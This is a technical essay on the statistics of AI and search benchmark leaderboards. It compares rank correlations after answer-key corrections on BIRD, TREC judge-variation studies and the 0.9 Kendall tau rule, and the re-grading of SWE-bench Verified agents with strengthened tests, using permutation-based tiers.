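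On the z scale the two correlations are 1.04 and 0.33, a difference of 0.71. For independent samples the variances add, so the standard error of the difference is √(0.118 + 0.081) = 0.45. The difference is 1.6 standard errors, and p is about 0.11. Samples this small could differ by that much even if the true correlation were the same in both studies, so the results don't necessarily contradict each other. The studies also used different corrections and grading methods, so a real difference would not be surprising either.

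The 0.85 and the 0.32 are harder to compare, because they share both the 16 agents and the ranking on the uncorrected subset. Their errors are therefore related:

Var(z₁ − z₂) = Var(z₁) + Var(z₂) − 2 Cov(z₁, z₂)

The covariance depends on a third correlation, between the full set and the corrected subset, which Jin and colleagues don't report. Three correlations among the same agents have to be compatible, so with the other two at 0.85 and 0.32, the missing one must lie between −0.23 and 0.77. The standard large-sample formula for overlapping correlations, with Bonett and Wright's larger variance, gives p-values from about 0.05 at −0.23 to less than 0.001 at 0.77. A correlation of 0.3 gives roughly 0.02.

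So the two correlations probably differ, although this doesn't follow from either published p-value. Anyone with the three lists of scores could use a bootstrap instead of the formula. They would draw 16 agents with replacement from the original 16, compute both correlations for the drawn agents, record the difference, and repeat this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the differences is an approximate 95% interval for the difference between the correlations.

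Even a confirmed difference would not isolate the effect of annotation errors, because the 0.85 correlation reflects a change of questions, while the 0.32 reflects a change of answers and a new run of every agent. It would be better to compare the 0.32 with the correlation that regrading and re-running would produce by chance.

### How much reshuffling luck would produce

On average, the corrections changed the verdict on 24.4 of an agent's 100 answers. If each change were equally likely to add or subtract one point, independently of the others, the net change in an agent's score would have a standard deviation of √24.4, or about 5 points. The agents' original scores also have a standard deviation of 5.0 points, so this much noise would lower the expected ρ to about 0.7 without favouring any agent.

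A slightly more realistic model lowers the expected correlation further. Agents with more right answers have more that regrading can mark wrong and fewer that it can mark right. On average, 8.0 of an agent's 62 right answers became wrong, and 16.4 of its 38 wrong answers became right. If every agent's answers flipped at those two rates, a 10-point lead would shrink to about 4.4 points, and the old and new rankings would correlate at only about 0.45. With 16 agents, an observed correlation of 0.32 would be quite ordinary.

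The claim that annotation errors distorted the leaderboard still holds in one sense, since rank flips caused by wrong reference answers are an effect of those errors. But, as on SWE-bench Verified, a low ρ among closely matched agents is poor evidence that the errors systematically favoured the wrong agents.

The score changes are better evidence. Their standard deviation is 7.9 points, well above the 5 points that coin tosses would produce. If the flips were independent, a spread that wide among 16 agents would occur about once in a thousand, so the corrections seem to have helped some agents more than others.

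However, flips are not independent across agents. When experts repair a wrong reference query, every agent that had written the right query gains a point. A gain shared by all agents doesn't change their order, so the coin-toss model overstates how far chance would spread the agents apart, which makes the observed 7.9 more surprising.

The scores of similar agents also move together, which has the opposite effect. Ten of the 16 agents ran on GPT-4o. If GPT-4o tends to interpret a question in a particular way, correcting that question may change most of the ten scores at once, and a few such questions could open a wide gap between these agents and the rest. The 16 changes then amount to far fewer than 16 independent observations, and "once in a thousand" is too strong. In the published scores, the ten GPT-4o agents gained 11.1 points on average and the other six gained 3.2. Those six include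 all four agents whose models were fine-tuned for SQL, so the small gains of the fine-tuned agents could come from the fine-tuning, as the earlier comparison suggested, or from the base model.

Rerunning an agent can also change its score. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified with three models and two scaffolds. The score from a single run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. The standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature 0, the setting meant to make a model's output as repeatable as possible.

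If the variability per task were the same, scores on 100 tasks instead of 500 would have a standard deviation √5 times as large, or more than 3 points per run. The difference between two runs would have a standard deviation of nearly 5 points, as much as the coin tosses produce. These figures are probably too high for BIRD, because agents that write one database query probably vary less than agents that spend an hour editing a code repository.

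*Accelerate Bench* (2026), a benchmark on making programs run faster, shows how re-running agents changes their ranking when the grading stays the same. Eight agents attempted every task three times. Kendall's τ between any two rounds was 0.79 to 0.86, and ρ calculated from the published scores was 0.90 to 0.95. So even if a perfect correction changed no verdicts, re-running the agents would be unlikely to give a ρ of 1. The eight agents' average scores ranged from 12% to 36%. BIRD's 16 agents were within 17 points of each other, so the same amount of noise would reorder them more.

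### Data that would separate the explanations

Several additional measurements would make it much easier to tell these explanations apart:

- Repeat runs on the uncorrected questions, whose correlation with each other is the value that 0.32 should fall short of.
- The queries from the first run, regraded against the repaired references wherever the question and hint stayed the same. This removes the noise of fresh runs for those questions.
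- A second random sample of 100 questions, corrected in the same way. If CHESS and MAC-SQL gained again and GSR fell behind again, the shifts would reflect something lasting about the agents.
- The same scaffolds on two or three different base models, which would separate an effect of the scaffold from an effect of GPT-4o.

The first two take little effort compared with the expert time spent on the corrections. The third takes a lot of effort, but it is the only one that is relevant to the other 1,434 questions.

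### Agents that are not a random sample

All of these p-values and intervals assume that the agents are independent draws from a larger population, and leaderboards violate this assumption more often than any other. Developers build many scaffolds on the same few models, copy each other's methods and submit several versions of one system. Related agents tend to rank close together in both rankings, so each one adds to n but provides less information than an independent agent would.

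If each of the five agents with ρ = 0.8 and an exact p-value of 0.13 were entered three times under different names, the copies would tie with each other, ρ would remain exactly 0.8, and n would rise to 15. The t approximation would then give p = 0.0003, although the copies add no new information. Real leaderboards contain near-copies more often than exact ones, but near-copies also make p-values too small and intervals too narrow, including the interval of −0.22 to 0.71 for BIRD.

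Among the ten BIRD agents that ran on GPT-4o, the original and corrected rankings correlate at 0.02, with a 95% interval of about −0.62 to 0.64. The original order of these ten therefore gave no usable indication of the corrected order, though the interval is so wide that this could be chance. The correlation of 0.32 across all 16 agents came mostly from the other six, and much of it from SFT CodeS-15B, which was joint last before the correction and last after it. Without that agent, ρ drops to 0.17. Leaving out GSR, one of the agents that fell furthest, raises ρ to 0.43.

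The choice of agents can affect the rank correlation as much as the correction does. Three of the 14 models in Hu and colleagues' table score far below the rest, at about 1%, 10% and 34% on the corrected questions, while the next-weakest scores 53%. These three rank last on both the original and corrected questions, as they would after almost any correction. Without them, ρ falls from 0.78 to 0.54, the 95% interval becomes −0.14 to 0.87, and the correlation is no longer significant.

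Jin and colleagues did not sample their agents at random either, since they could run only agents with public code. These may be older or simpler than the agents companies keep private, and no formula corrects for that. Resampling whole families of related agents in the bootstrap, instead of single agents, would give a wider and more realistic interval, but ten of the 16 agents belong to one family, which leaves few families to resample.

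Someone who only wants to choose among these 16 agents does not need to treat them as a sample from a larger population. In that case, 0.32 is simply the correlation between the two lists. The remaining uncertainty comes from the choice of 100 questions and from running each agent only once, and neither the published p-values nor Fisher's interval measures it.

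## Search-engine evaluation at TREC and the 0.9 threshold

Since the 1960s, search-engine researchers have compared how systems rank under different graders. Much of this work comes from the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The work led to a widely used rule of thumb that two rankings are equivalent if their Kendall's τ is at least 0.9.

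TREC gives participants a collection of documents and typically about 50 topics, each describing something a user wants to know. Participants submit runs, each containing one system's ranked list of documents for every topic. Assessors then judge which documents are relevant. They can't read the whole collection, so they merge the top documents from all the runs and judge only those, a method called pooling that Voorhees describes in *Philosophy of IR Evaluation*. Any document outside the pool counts as irrelevant. Topics correspond to the tasks of an agent benchmark, runs to the agents, and relevance judgments to the answer key.

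The usual score for one topic is average precision. Each relevant document in a system's list gets a value equal to the share of documents up to and including it that are relevant. Relevant documents that the system missed get zero. Average precision is the mean of these values. If a topic has three relevant documents and a system lists two of them, in first and third place, its average precision is (1 + 2/3 + 0)/3 = 0.56. Systems are ranked by their mean average precision over all topics, called MAP.

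### Different judges, similar rankings

People often disagree about whether a document is relevant, and critics argued that this made the rankings worthless. Voorhees (1998) tested the objection by ranking the same runs using different judges' relevance assessments. A longer version of the study appeared in 2000.

The main experiment used 48 topics from TREC-4. Each topic had one primary and two secondary assessors. There were 14 assessors in all, according to NIST's *Experiment 1*. The secondary assessors judged a sample of each pool. According to Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, this sample contained up to 200 documents that the primary assessor had judged relevant and 200 judged not relevant. Picking one of the three assessors for each topic gives a complete set of judgments. There are 3⁴⁸ (about 8 × 10²²)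 such sets, so Voorhees ranked the runs under a sample of them.

NIST's *Consistency* reports a mean τ of 0.938 between these rankings, so about 97 of every 100 pairs of runs kept their order when the judges changed. The judges agreed far less about which documents were relevant. Parry and colleagues put the overlap at 0.36, meaning that the judges agreed on about a third of the documents that at least one of them had accepted as relevant. The absolute scores also changed with the judge, but Voorhees concluded that comparisons between systems were stable.

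A later question-answering experiment at TREC-8 more closely resembles correcting an agent benchmark, because it included an adjudicated answer key that settled the judges' disagreements. Three judges had marked each of 198 questions, and NIST's *Judgment Sets (“Qrels”)* describes a sample of about 100,000 single-judge keys. NIST's *Compute Correlation among Rankings* gives a mean τ of 0.956 between the single-judge rankings and the adjudicated one, or about 18 swapped pairs, which implies about 41 systems and 820 pairs. Two single-judge rankings differed by 15 pairs on average, so adjudication changed the order only slightly more than switching judges did.

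On BIRD, by comparison, 42 of 109 untied pairs changed order after the correction. One reason for the difference is that NIST rescored the same output, while Jin and colleagues reran every agent. Another is that a strict or lenient judge affects all the systems, so much of the effect cancels in comparisons between them. The TREC systems also differed much more in quality.

Parry and colleagues repeated the experiment on a 2019 TREC collection whose topics are short queries with no further description and whose judges use four grades of relevance. Two new annotators judged each topic. The overlap was only 0.15, but τ was 0.897. Their summary lists 0.890 for Voorhees's study, lower than NIST's mean of 0.938. But some recent systems dropped considerably under the new judgments, especially closed language models and systems that had learned from their output. Parry and colleagues suspect that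 years of development on the same collection have fitted some systems to the original judges' opinions. If so, the overall τ is a poor guide to how those systems would fare under other judges.

### How 0.9 became a rule

Researchers usually cite *Evaluation by Highly Relevant Documents* (Voorhees, 2001) as the source of the threshold. *What Does Affect the Correlation Among Evaluation Measures?* (Ferro, 2017) describes two cut-offs that other researchers adopted: a τ of at least 0.9 indicates equivalent rankings, and a τ below 0.8 indicates noticeable changes.

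The judge experiments give a reason for the 0.9 threshold. If rankings under two equally competent judges agree at about 0.94, then a cheaper method that agrees with the official ranking at 0.9 changes the ranking only slightly more than switching judges would. But this argument depends on how closely judges agree at TREC, and other benchmarks may be less consistent. Repeated rounds of Accelerate Bench, for example, agreed at only 0.79 to 0.86, so even a repeat of that benchmark would fail a 0.9 threshold.

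Researchers nevertheless applied the 0.9 threshold to other questions. Yilmaz, Aslam and Robertson (2008), in *A New Rank Correlation Coefficient for Information Retrieval*, observe that in most papers using τ, researchers aim for 0.9 and call their method good if they exceed it. The three cite work on judging fewer documents, including an earlier paper by two of them.

What a τ of 0.9 permits also depends on the number of systems. It allows 5% of the pairs to disagree. With five systems, swapping one pair of neighbours already lowers τ to 0.8, so only identical rankings pass. With seven, one swap passes, at 0.905. Now suppose that the best of n systems falls to last place while the others keep their order. This reverses n − 1 pairs, so

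τ = 1 − 4/n

If a method ranks the best of 40 systems last but orders the others correctly, its Kendall's tau with the reference ranking is exactly 0.9. With 50 systems, the same error gives 0.92, so the method would still meet the threshold.

Falls in real evaluations are smaller, but they too can occur when τ is high. Slides from the 2020 meeting of CLEF, a European evaluation forum, list the largest fall of any single run beside each τ. In one comparison on a TREC collection from 2017, τ was 0.937 and one run fell 11 places.

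### Adding weak systems raises τ

Sanderson and Soboroff (2007), in *Problems with Kendall's Tau*, warned that such thresholds are less reliable than people had assumed. In a passage Ferro quotes, they explain that τ tends to be higher when the runs' scores cover a wide range.

For example, suppose ten systems are so similar that two evaluations order them independently at random. On average, the evaluations order half of the 45 pairs differently, and τ is 0. Now suppose the comparison also includes weaker systems whose scores are far enough apart that both evaluations always place them correctly.

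| Weaker systems added | All pairs | Pairs in opposite orders | τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 22.5 | 0 |
| 10 | 190 | 22.5 | 0.76 |
| 21 | 465 | 22.5 | 0.90 |
| 40 | 1,225 | 22.5 | 0.96 |

With 21 weak systems the comparison reaches the threshold, although it still gives no information about which of the ten good systems is best.

Yilmaz and colleagues found something close to this in the TREC-8 data, where the ten best systems had MAP scores above 0.3 and the ten worst had scores below 0.1. They compared the full ranking with rankings based on far fewer judgments.

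| Documents judged per run and topic | τ, all systems | τ, ten best |
|---|---|---|
| First only | 0.733 | −0.378 |
| First six | 0.898 | 0.156 |

With six documents, τ is almost 0.9, but only 26 of the 45 pairs among the ten best systems are in the right order. With one document, 31 of those 45 pairs are in the wrong order, while the ten worst systems are almost perfectly ordered (τ = 0.955).

The effect also works in the other direction, so a narrow range of scores can put 0.9 out of reach. Suppose that each evaluation adds independent errors with standard deviation e to true scores with standard deviation σ. The correlation between the two sets of scores is then r = σ²/(σ² + e²), and for normally distributed scores

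τ = (2/π) arcsin r

Reaching τ = 0.9 requires r = 0.988, so σ must be about nine times e. The original scores of the 16 BIRD agents had a standard deviation of 5.0 points. Even if all of that spread reflected real differences between the agents, the error would have to stay below 0.6 points, which is less than one question out of 100. No realistic correction of 100 questions could be expected to pass the TREC threshold with those agents.

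A common response is to leave out the weakest systems before computing τ. Ferro tested this on seven TREC collections, comparing the rankings that eight scoring measures produce. Removing weak systems changed the values of τ but had little effect on which measures appeared similar to each other. This supports comparing several τ values computed on the same systems, but whether a single τ passes a fixed threshold can still depend on which systems are included. Ferro also found that the number of topics affected the correlations more than the number of systems did, so including more systems on a leaderboard doesn't make up for having few tasks.

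### Giving more weight to the top

People who consult a leaderboard usually care most about its first few places. Yilmaz and colleagues therefore proposed the AP correlation, τ_ap, named after average precision. Pick any system in the tested ranking except the first, then pick one of the systems above it, and check whether the reference ranking puts the two in the same order. If p′ is the probability that it does, then τ_ap = 2p′ − 1. Written out for N systems,

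τ_ap = (2/(N − 1)) Σᵢ C(i)/(i − 1) − 1, with i running from 2 to N

where C(i) is the number of systems above place i that belong above the system at place i. Each place has equal weight in the sum, but place 2 involves one pair and place 8 involves seven, so a single wrong pair near the top costs more.

Their example has eight systems whose true order is 1 to 8. One method gets the top half wrong and another the bottom half.

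| Place i | First method | C(i)/(i − 1) | Second method | C(i)/(i − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | | 1 | |
| 2 | 3 | 0/1 | 2 | 1/1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0/2 | 3 | 2/2 |
| 4 | 2 | 1/3 | 4 | 3/3 |
| 5 | 5 | 4/4 | 8 | 4/4 |
| 6 | 6 | 5/5 | 7 | 4/5 |
| 7 | 7 | 6/6 | 5 | 4/6 |
| 8 | 8 | 7/7 | 6 | 5/7 |
| Sum | | 4.33 | | 6.18 |

Both methods reverse five of the 28 pairs, so τ is 0.64 for each. But τ_ap is (2/7) × 4.33 − 1 = 0.24 for the first method and (2/7) × 6.18 − 1 = 0.77 for the second. When errors are spread evenly over the ranking, τ_ap equals τ on average, so a τ_ap well below τ indicates that errors are concentrated near the top.

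Yilmaz and colleagues used τ_ap to re-examine a proposal by Sanderson and Joho to judge only the documents found by a single manual run, in which a person had helped with the search. Most such runs had given a τ of about 0.9 or higher. For one run from TREC-7, τ was 0.956 for the fully automatic systems and 0.954 when manual ones were included, while τ_ap dropped from 0.939 to 0.864. With the manual systems included, the system ranked first using that run's judgments was actually the 11th best.

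The value of τ_ap depends on which ranking serves as the reference, although one can average the two directions. According to Ferro, it doesn't handle ties and has no accepted threshold. It also puts the most weight on the top of the list, where scores on agent leaderboards are often closest, so a low τ_ap may come from a few swaps between agents whose scores are too close to distinguish.

One remedy is to weight each reversed pair by the gap between its scores. *A few good topics* (Guiver, Mizzaro and Robertson, 2009) defines a weighted error rate as the sum of the reference score gaps for the reversed pairs, divided by the sum for all pairs. The close and distant swaps among agents P, Q, R and S had the same ρ and τ, but their weighted error rates are 0.2% and 17%, with the corrected scores as the reference.

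### Good and bad subsets of topics

Guiver and colleagues used this measure and two others to study whether some topics are better than others for ranking systems. They took the 50 topics and 129 runs of TREC-8 and removed the worst quarter of the runs, which left 96. For each subset size, they looked for the sets of topics whose MAP scores correlated best and worst with the scores on all 50, and computed the average correlation over subsets of that size.

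To reach a correlation of 0.95 with the full set of 50 topics, the best choice of topics needed 6, an average random choice 22, and the worst choice 41. These are Pearson correlations between scores, and the target is looser than it sounds, since for normally distributed scores 0.95 corresponds to a τ of only about 0.80. The pattern was much the same with τ or the weighted error rate.

The figure of 6 topics is optimistic because there are nearly 16 million ways to choose 6 topics from 50, and the best subset would look good partly by luck. Guiver and colleagues therefore split the runs at random into two halves of 48, chose topics using one half and tested them on the other. The advantage shrank, but the chosen subsets still beat the average subset in almost all cases.

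That test was too easy, as they acknowledge. As on agent leaderboards, many entries are minor variants of one system, and a random split puts variants in both halves. A second test avoided this problem by splitting the topics instead, with 25 to choose from and 25 to predict. The best single topic from the first group predicted scores on the second with a correlation above 0.75, while it took nine randomly chosen topics to do as well. The advantage of choosing the best topics was small for larger subsets. But this test used the same runs throughout, so it doesn't show whether the chosen topics would work for a new kind of system.

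Bad topics were easier to identify than good ones. The same topics kept appearing in the worst subsets of different sizes, while the topics in the best subsets varied. In one group of 25 topics, the best subset of nine and the best subset of ten had no topic in common. Guiver and colleagues infer that good topics complement each other, so ranking topics individually and keeping the top few may not give a good subset. They suggest that excluding bad topics may be more reliable than selecting good ones.

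Later work confirmed the basic result but did not produce a dependable way to use it. *Reproduce and Improve* reproduced the main findings with a faster evolutionary search. *Fewer topics?* found that good subsets miss some statistically significant differences between systems, though far fewer than random subsets do. It also found fairly large subsets that rank systems inaccurately, and concluded that the field still lacked selection methods guaranteed to be stable on new collections. Guiver and colleagues had not offered a practical method either, because their search needs every system's results on every topic before it can begin.

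These comparisons all treat the ranking on the full set as correct, but 50 topics are a small sample of what users might search for. Urbano and Marrero (2017) developed ways to estimate the expected τ between an observed ranking and the true one, particularly for small sets of topics. If that τ is only 0.8 for the full set, a subset that agrees with the full set at 0.9 has partly reproduced the full set's errors.

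## SWE-bench Verified re-graded with stronger tests

The maintainers of SWE-bench Verified publish a verdict on every task for every agent, and most teams release the code their agent wrote, so researchers can correct the grading without rerunning any agent. This avoids the rerun noise that complicates the BIRD comparison. When Yu and colleagues re-graded 30 leading agents, ρ between the old and new rankings was 0.82, and they concluded that the leaderboard was unstable. But Dong and colleagues found that random deletions reorder neighbouring agents about as much as this re-grading did.

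### How tests grade a patch

Each task comes from a bug report or request that developers have already resolved in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The agent reads the report, edits a copy of the old code and submits its edits as a patch. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that the grader then runs two groups of tests, which the agent never sees. The fail-to-pass tests come from the developers' fix, and they fail on the old code but pass on the repaired code. The pass-to-pass tests passed before the fix and check that the patch has broken nothing else.

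The developers wrote these tests to check their own solution, so the tests can miss mistakes that only other solutions make. In the database password task mentioned earlier, from the web framework Django, the password is passed in an environment variable, which must be text, so the developers' patch (the reference patch) converts it with `str(passwd)`. The 25 faulty patches left out this conversion, including one from TRAE with the model Doubao-Seed-Code, the agent at the top of the leaderboard.

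For SWE-bench Verified, 93 developers screened 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench, and 68.3% were filtered out. The developers rated whether each description was clear and whether the tests might reject valid solutions, but they could report tests that accept wrong solutions only in an optional comment field. The screening was therefore much better at finding tests that were too strict than tests that were too weak.

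*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) also found that the grader ignored test files that the developers' fix had not modified, so a patch could break something covered by those files and still count as a success.

### UTBoost

*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to write additional tests for SWE-bench. The model located the files, functions and lines where a test belonged, then wrote the test. UTBoost ran each test on the reference patch and the agents' patches. If an agent's patch behaved differently from the reference patch, two authors checked by hand whether the original tests had been too weak.

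Twenty-six of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified had weak tests. Agents had submitted 584 patches that passed the original tests for these tasks, and 92 of them failed the new tests. The parser, the part of the grader that reads test names and results from a log, also mishandled names that spanned two lines, among other errors. Repairing it changed the list of required tests for 271 tasks and exposed 79 wrong patches. Together, the new tests and the repaired parser exposed 169 distinct wrong patches.

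Re-grading changed the rank of 11 of the 45 agents on the December 2024 leaderboard. Amazon Q Developer had led devlo by 55.0% to 54.2%, but after re-grading they tied at 53.6%. The overall order barely changed, with a rank correlation (ρ) of about 0.999 based on the published scores. Scores ranged from 0.4% to 55%, and several of the 11 changes only separated agents that had been tied.

### SWE-ABS

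Boxi Yu and Pinjia He, two of the UTBoost authors, then worked with a larger group on SWE-ABS, which looks for weak tests more aggressively. It works in two stages, both run by GPT-5:

1. The model writes new tests from the task description, the reference patch and the existing tests. It removes requirements that only the reference patch would meet, such as the exact wording of an error message. The software then identifies the lines of code that the fix affects, and the model adds tests for any that no test has run yet.
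2. The model writes patches that are subtly wrong but pass the existing tests. For each one that survives the tests from the first stage, it writes another test to catch it. It also writes correct variants of the reference patch and loosens any test that rejects them. Three language models vote on which variants are correct.

The first stage alone found patches that had been graded as passing but were failures in 198 tasks, and adding the second stage raised the number to 251. The whole procedure cost about $1,250.

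Yu and colleagues applied the new tests to 11,041 passing patches from the top 30 agents, using submissions up to 31 December 2025. They also ran UTBoost's tests on the same patches.

| | UTBoost | SWE-ABS without 53 over-strict tasks | SWE-ABS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks where a passing patch now fails | 10 | 206 | 251 |
| Patches rejected | 105 | 1,683 | 2,184 |
| Average fall in score (points) | 0.70 | 11.22 | 14.56 |
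| Agents that changed rank | 24 | 25 | 30 |
| ρ with original ranking | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.82 |

The top score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and the agent that had it, TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code, dropped to fifth place.

The preprint's appendix gives ρ as 0.79, but the full list of scores supports 0.82. Computing ρ with mid-ranks for ties gives 0.823, and applying the shortcut formula to the listed ranks gives 0.833. The accompanying ICML 2026 slides also give 0.82, so the 0.79 is probably left over from an earlier version.

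### Tests that were too strict

A new test can also reject a correct patch. In one task, the testing tool pytest crashed when displaying raw bytes. The reference patch fixed this and happened to shorten the displayed value to 42 characters. One of the generated tests then required the displayed value to stay within 42 characters, a limit that was not in the bug report.

Yu and colleagues inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks and found such requirements in 53. For the middle column of the table, they left those 53 tasks out of the correction. The last column shows the results after they revised or removed the tests with such requirements.

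They call 53 out of 500 a false-negative rate of 10.6%. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that this is the share of tasks with problematic tests, not the share of valid patches that the tests reject, which no one has measured. The authors examined 100 rejected patches by hand and sorted them by type of error (47 had faulty logic and 35 were incomplete fixes), but none of the named types was for a correct patch.

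The two SWE-ABS columns give some reason to worry about the 53 tasks even after the repairs. These tasks make up 11% of the benchmark but account for 23% of the rejections (501 of 2,184), or 9.5 per task compared with 3.8 for the other 447. Their original tests may have been unusually weak, or some of the repaired tests may still be too strict. This matters little for the ranking, since ρ is 0.86 without these tasks and 0.82 with them.

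### What 30 rank changes amount to

All 30 agents changed rank under SWE-ABS. Yu and colleagues present this in their slides as evidence that "the leaderboard is not stable". The count means very little unless we know how far the agents moved. All 30 ranks would change if each agent swapped places with one neighbour, which would give a ρ of 0.993, or if the ranking were completely reversed, which would give a ρ of −1. Even a random shuffle leaves one agent in its old place on average.

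UTBoost's tests changed 24 ranks, and the SWE-ABS tests without the 53 tasks changed 25. But the published ρ values of 0.98 and 0.86 imply that Σd², the sum of the squared rank changes, was about 90 for UTBoost and 630 for SWE-ABS.

With the full SWE-ABS correction, agents moved four places on average, but 14 of the 30 moved only one or two. TRAE's May 2025 entry and mini-SWE-agent with Claude 4.5 Sonnet had both scored 70.6% and were listed 28th and 29th. They swapped places because mini-SWE-agent was one task ahead after the correction.

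Some of the moves were much longer:

| Agent | Original score (%) | Rank | Corrected score (%) | Rank | Share of passes rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE + Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8 | 1 | 62.2 | 5 | 21.1 |
| live-SWE-agent + Gemini 3 Pro | 77.4 | 2 | 65.4 | 1 | 15.5 |
| TRAE (June 2025) | 75.2 | 7 | 58.0 | 18 | 22.9 |
| Sonar Foundation Agent | 75.0 | 8 | 64.2 | 2 | 14.4 |
| Salesforce SAGE (OpenHands) | 74.0 | 16 | 61.6 | 7 | 16.8 |
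| OpenHands + GPT-5 | 71.8 | 20 | 61.2 | 11 | 14.8 |
| Bloop | 71.2 | 25 | 59.6 | 14 | 16.3 |
| Warp (June 2025) | 71.0 | 26 | 52.6 | 30 | 25.9 |

Even a large change in rank can be a misleading measure of robustness. Sonar, OpenHands with GPT-5 and live-SWE-agent all lost a smaller share of their passes than Bloop, but the slides describe Bloop's patches as the most robust because it climbed furthest, 11 places. Bloop started in a four-way tie near the bottom, where a modest relative gain could move it past many competitors. Live-SWE-agent started second, so it could climb only one place.

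The original scores were also extremely close, with the agents in 7th to 16th place all within 1.2 points, or six tasks, of each other. As in the TREC evaluations, such a narrow range lowers the correlation. SWE-ABS also re-graded 29 models that had all run in the same simple scaffold, with original scores from 8% to 74.4%. It used the same tests, and the leading models lost about as many points as the top 30 agents did, but across this wider range the published scores give a ρ of about 0.99.

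### Two different lists of 30 agents

Dong and colleagues' τ of 0.51 is much lower than Yu and colleagues' ρ of 0.82, but the two studies ranked different sets of agents. Yu and colleagues used the top 30 at the end of 2025, while Dong and colleagues used the official top 30 on 1 September 2026, with SWE-ABS verdicts for those agents' patches.

The published figures confirm that the two lists' data differ. The top ten span 4.2 points in the earlier list and 3.6 in the later one. The strengthened tests reject a median of 20% of an agent's passes in the earlier list and 17.7% in the later one.

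Computing τ-b for the earlier list from its published scores separates the effect of the coefficient from that of the list. The result is 0.65, with 69 of the 411 untied pairs in reverse order. The drop from 0.82 to 0.65 therefore comes entirely from using τ-b instead of ρ, and the drop from 0.65 to 0.51 comes from the change of list and verdicts. The correction reversed a similar share of untied neighbouring pairs in both lists, 9 of 19 in the earlier one and 8 of 18 in the later one.

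### Deleting successes at random

Eight reversals out of 18 sounds like a lot. To find out whether it is, Dong and colleagues compared it with a correction that contains no information about which patches are wrong:

1. Start with each agent's passes under the original tests.
2. Delete about a sixth of them at random, which is roughly the share that the strengthened tests reject.
3. Recalculate the scores and count how many of the 18 neighbouring pairs have reversed.
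4. Repeat with new random deletions to see how much the count varies.

The typical count was again 8, and 95% of the counts fell between 4 and 11, so the count for the real correction was in the middle of that range.

This works only if the number of deletions varies by chance from agent to agent. Deleting exactly 17.7% of every agent's passes would shrink all the scores in proportion and keep their order, apart from rounding. If each pass has a 17.7% chance of deletion, an agent with 380 passes loses 67 on average, with a standard deviation of √(380 × 0.177 × 0.823) = 7.4. The difference in losses between two such agents has a standard deviation of about 10.5 tasks.

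A two-task lead, which is at the upper end of what is typical for neighbours, shrinks to 1.6 tasks on average. That is small compared with 10.5, so the trailing agent ends up ahead about 42% of the time. For a one-task lead, the figure is 45%. At these rates, about eight of the 18 pairs would reverse, which matches the simulation.

The same reasoning provides a baseline for ρ on Yu and colleagues' list. Their original scores have a standard deviation of 2.3 points. Deleting 19.8% of the passes at random would reduce this to 1.9 and add noise with a standard deviation of about 1.5. The old and new scores would then correlate at about

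1.9 / √(1.9² + 1.5²) = 0.78

and the ranks at slightly less. The observed ρ of 0.82 is no lower than that. On its own, then, it is not evidence that the weak tests had favoured particular agents.

This baseline probably overstates how much chance alone would reorder the agents. Like the coin-toss model for BIRD, it ignores changes that agents share. A stricter test often rejects many agents' patches at once, as the Django test did with 25. A more realistic baseline would keep the number of rejections on each task fixed and randomize only which of the passing agents receive them.

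The comparison also can't show that the correction was random, because a correction that systematically favoured some agents could reverse just as many of these small leads. Dong and colleagues therefore tested whether the share of rejected passes differs between agents. It ranges from 10.8% to 23.2%, which is far more variation than chance would explain (p < 0.0001).

After removing sampling noise, the original tests' errors vary between agents by about 2 points, at least five times the typical gap between neighbours. In 11 of the 18 pairs, the original tests overstated one agent's score significantly more than the other's, and by more than the gap between them, so the tests' errors could easily have produced the original order. But the corrected order is no more reliable, because the benchmark still can't distinguish any neighbouring pair.

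### How agents are grouped into tiers

Even when a leaderboard can't order neighbouring agents, it can still show groups, which Dong and colleagues call tiers. They go down the ranking and compare each agent with the leader of the current tier. If the agent is significantly worse than that leader, it starts a new tier and becomes its leader. Otherwise, it joins the current tier.

Because all agents attempt the same tasks, their results can be compared in pairs. The t-statistic for two agents is the average difference between their results on each task (1, 0 or −1), divided by its standard error. Tasks that both agents solve or both fail add nothing to the gap. If two agents disagree on 61 tasks, with the first solving 31 of them and the second 30, the t-statistic is about 1/√61 = 0.13, far from significant. The first agent would need to solve about 15 more of these tasks than the second,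 a lead of 3 points, to reach the usual significance threshold of 1.96.

A threshold of 1.96 would still be too low here. The leader is the best of many agents on this particular set of tasks and so has probably been a little lucky, and 30 agents make 435 pairs, some of which will look different by chance. Dong and colleagues set the threshold with a permutation test:

1. On each task, shuffle the results among the agents. If all agents were equally good, every such arrangement would be as likely as the real one.
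2. Calculate the t-statistic for every pair and keep only the largest.
3. Repeat many times. The value that the largest statistic exceeds in 5% of the shuffles is the threshold.
4. Set aside the pairs that exceed it, recalculate the threshold for the rest, and continue until no more pairs qualify.

This method, a step-down max-T test, keeps the chance of any false split at about 5%. In simulations with ten equally good agents, it split them 3% to 6% of the time. Holm's method, a standard correction for multiple tests, split them 11% to 24% of the time when it corrected only for the comparisons made while moving down the ranking.

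On the original verdicts, the top ten formed a single tier. They spanned 3.6 points, and the test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 6.3 points. In September 2024, when the top ten spanned 19.2 points, they formed three tiers. The test also divided ten real entries spaced 5.7 points apart into ten tiers, so it can separate agents when the gaps are large enough. Individual agents still had room to improve, since each solved less than 81% of the tasks while the ten together solved 91%.

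However, the single tier is not a firm result. When Dong and colleagues resampled the 500 tasks, the top ten split into two tiers 59% of the time. Agents in the same tier may also not be equally good, since a detection limit of 6.3 points could easily hide differences of 3 or 4 points.

### Other ways of drawing the tiers

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, independently audited the 30 July 2026 leaderboard and also found no significant difference between any two neighbouring agents in the top 30. They compared each of the 29 pairs using McNemar's test, which counts only the tasks that one agent solved and the other did not. The smallest p-value was 0.545.

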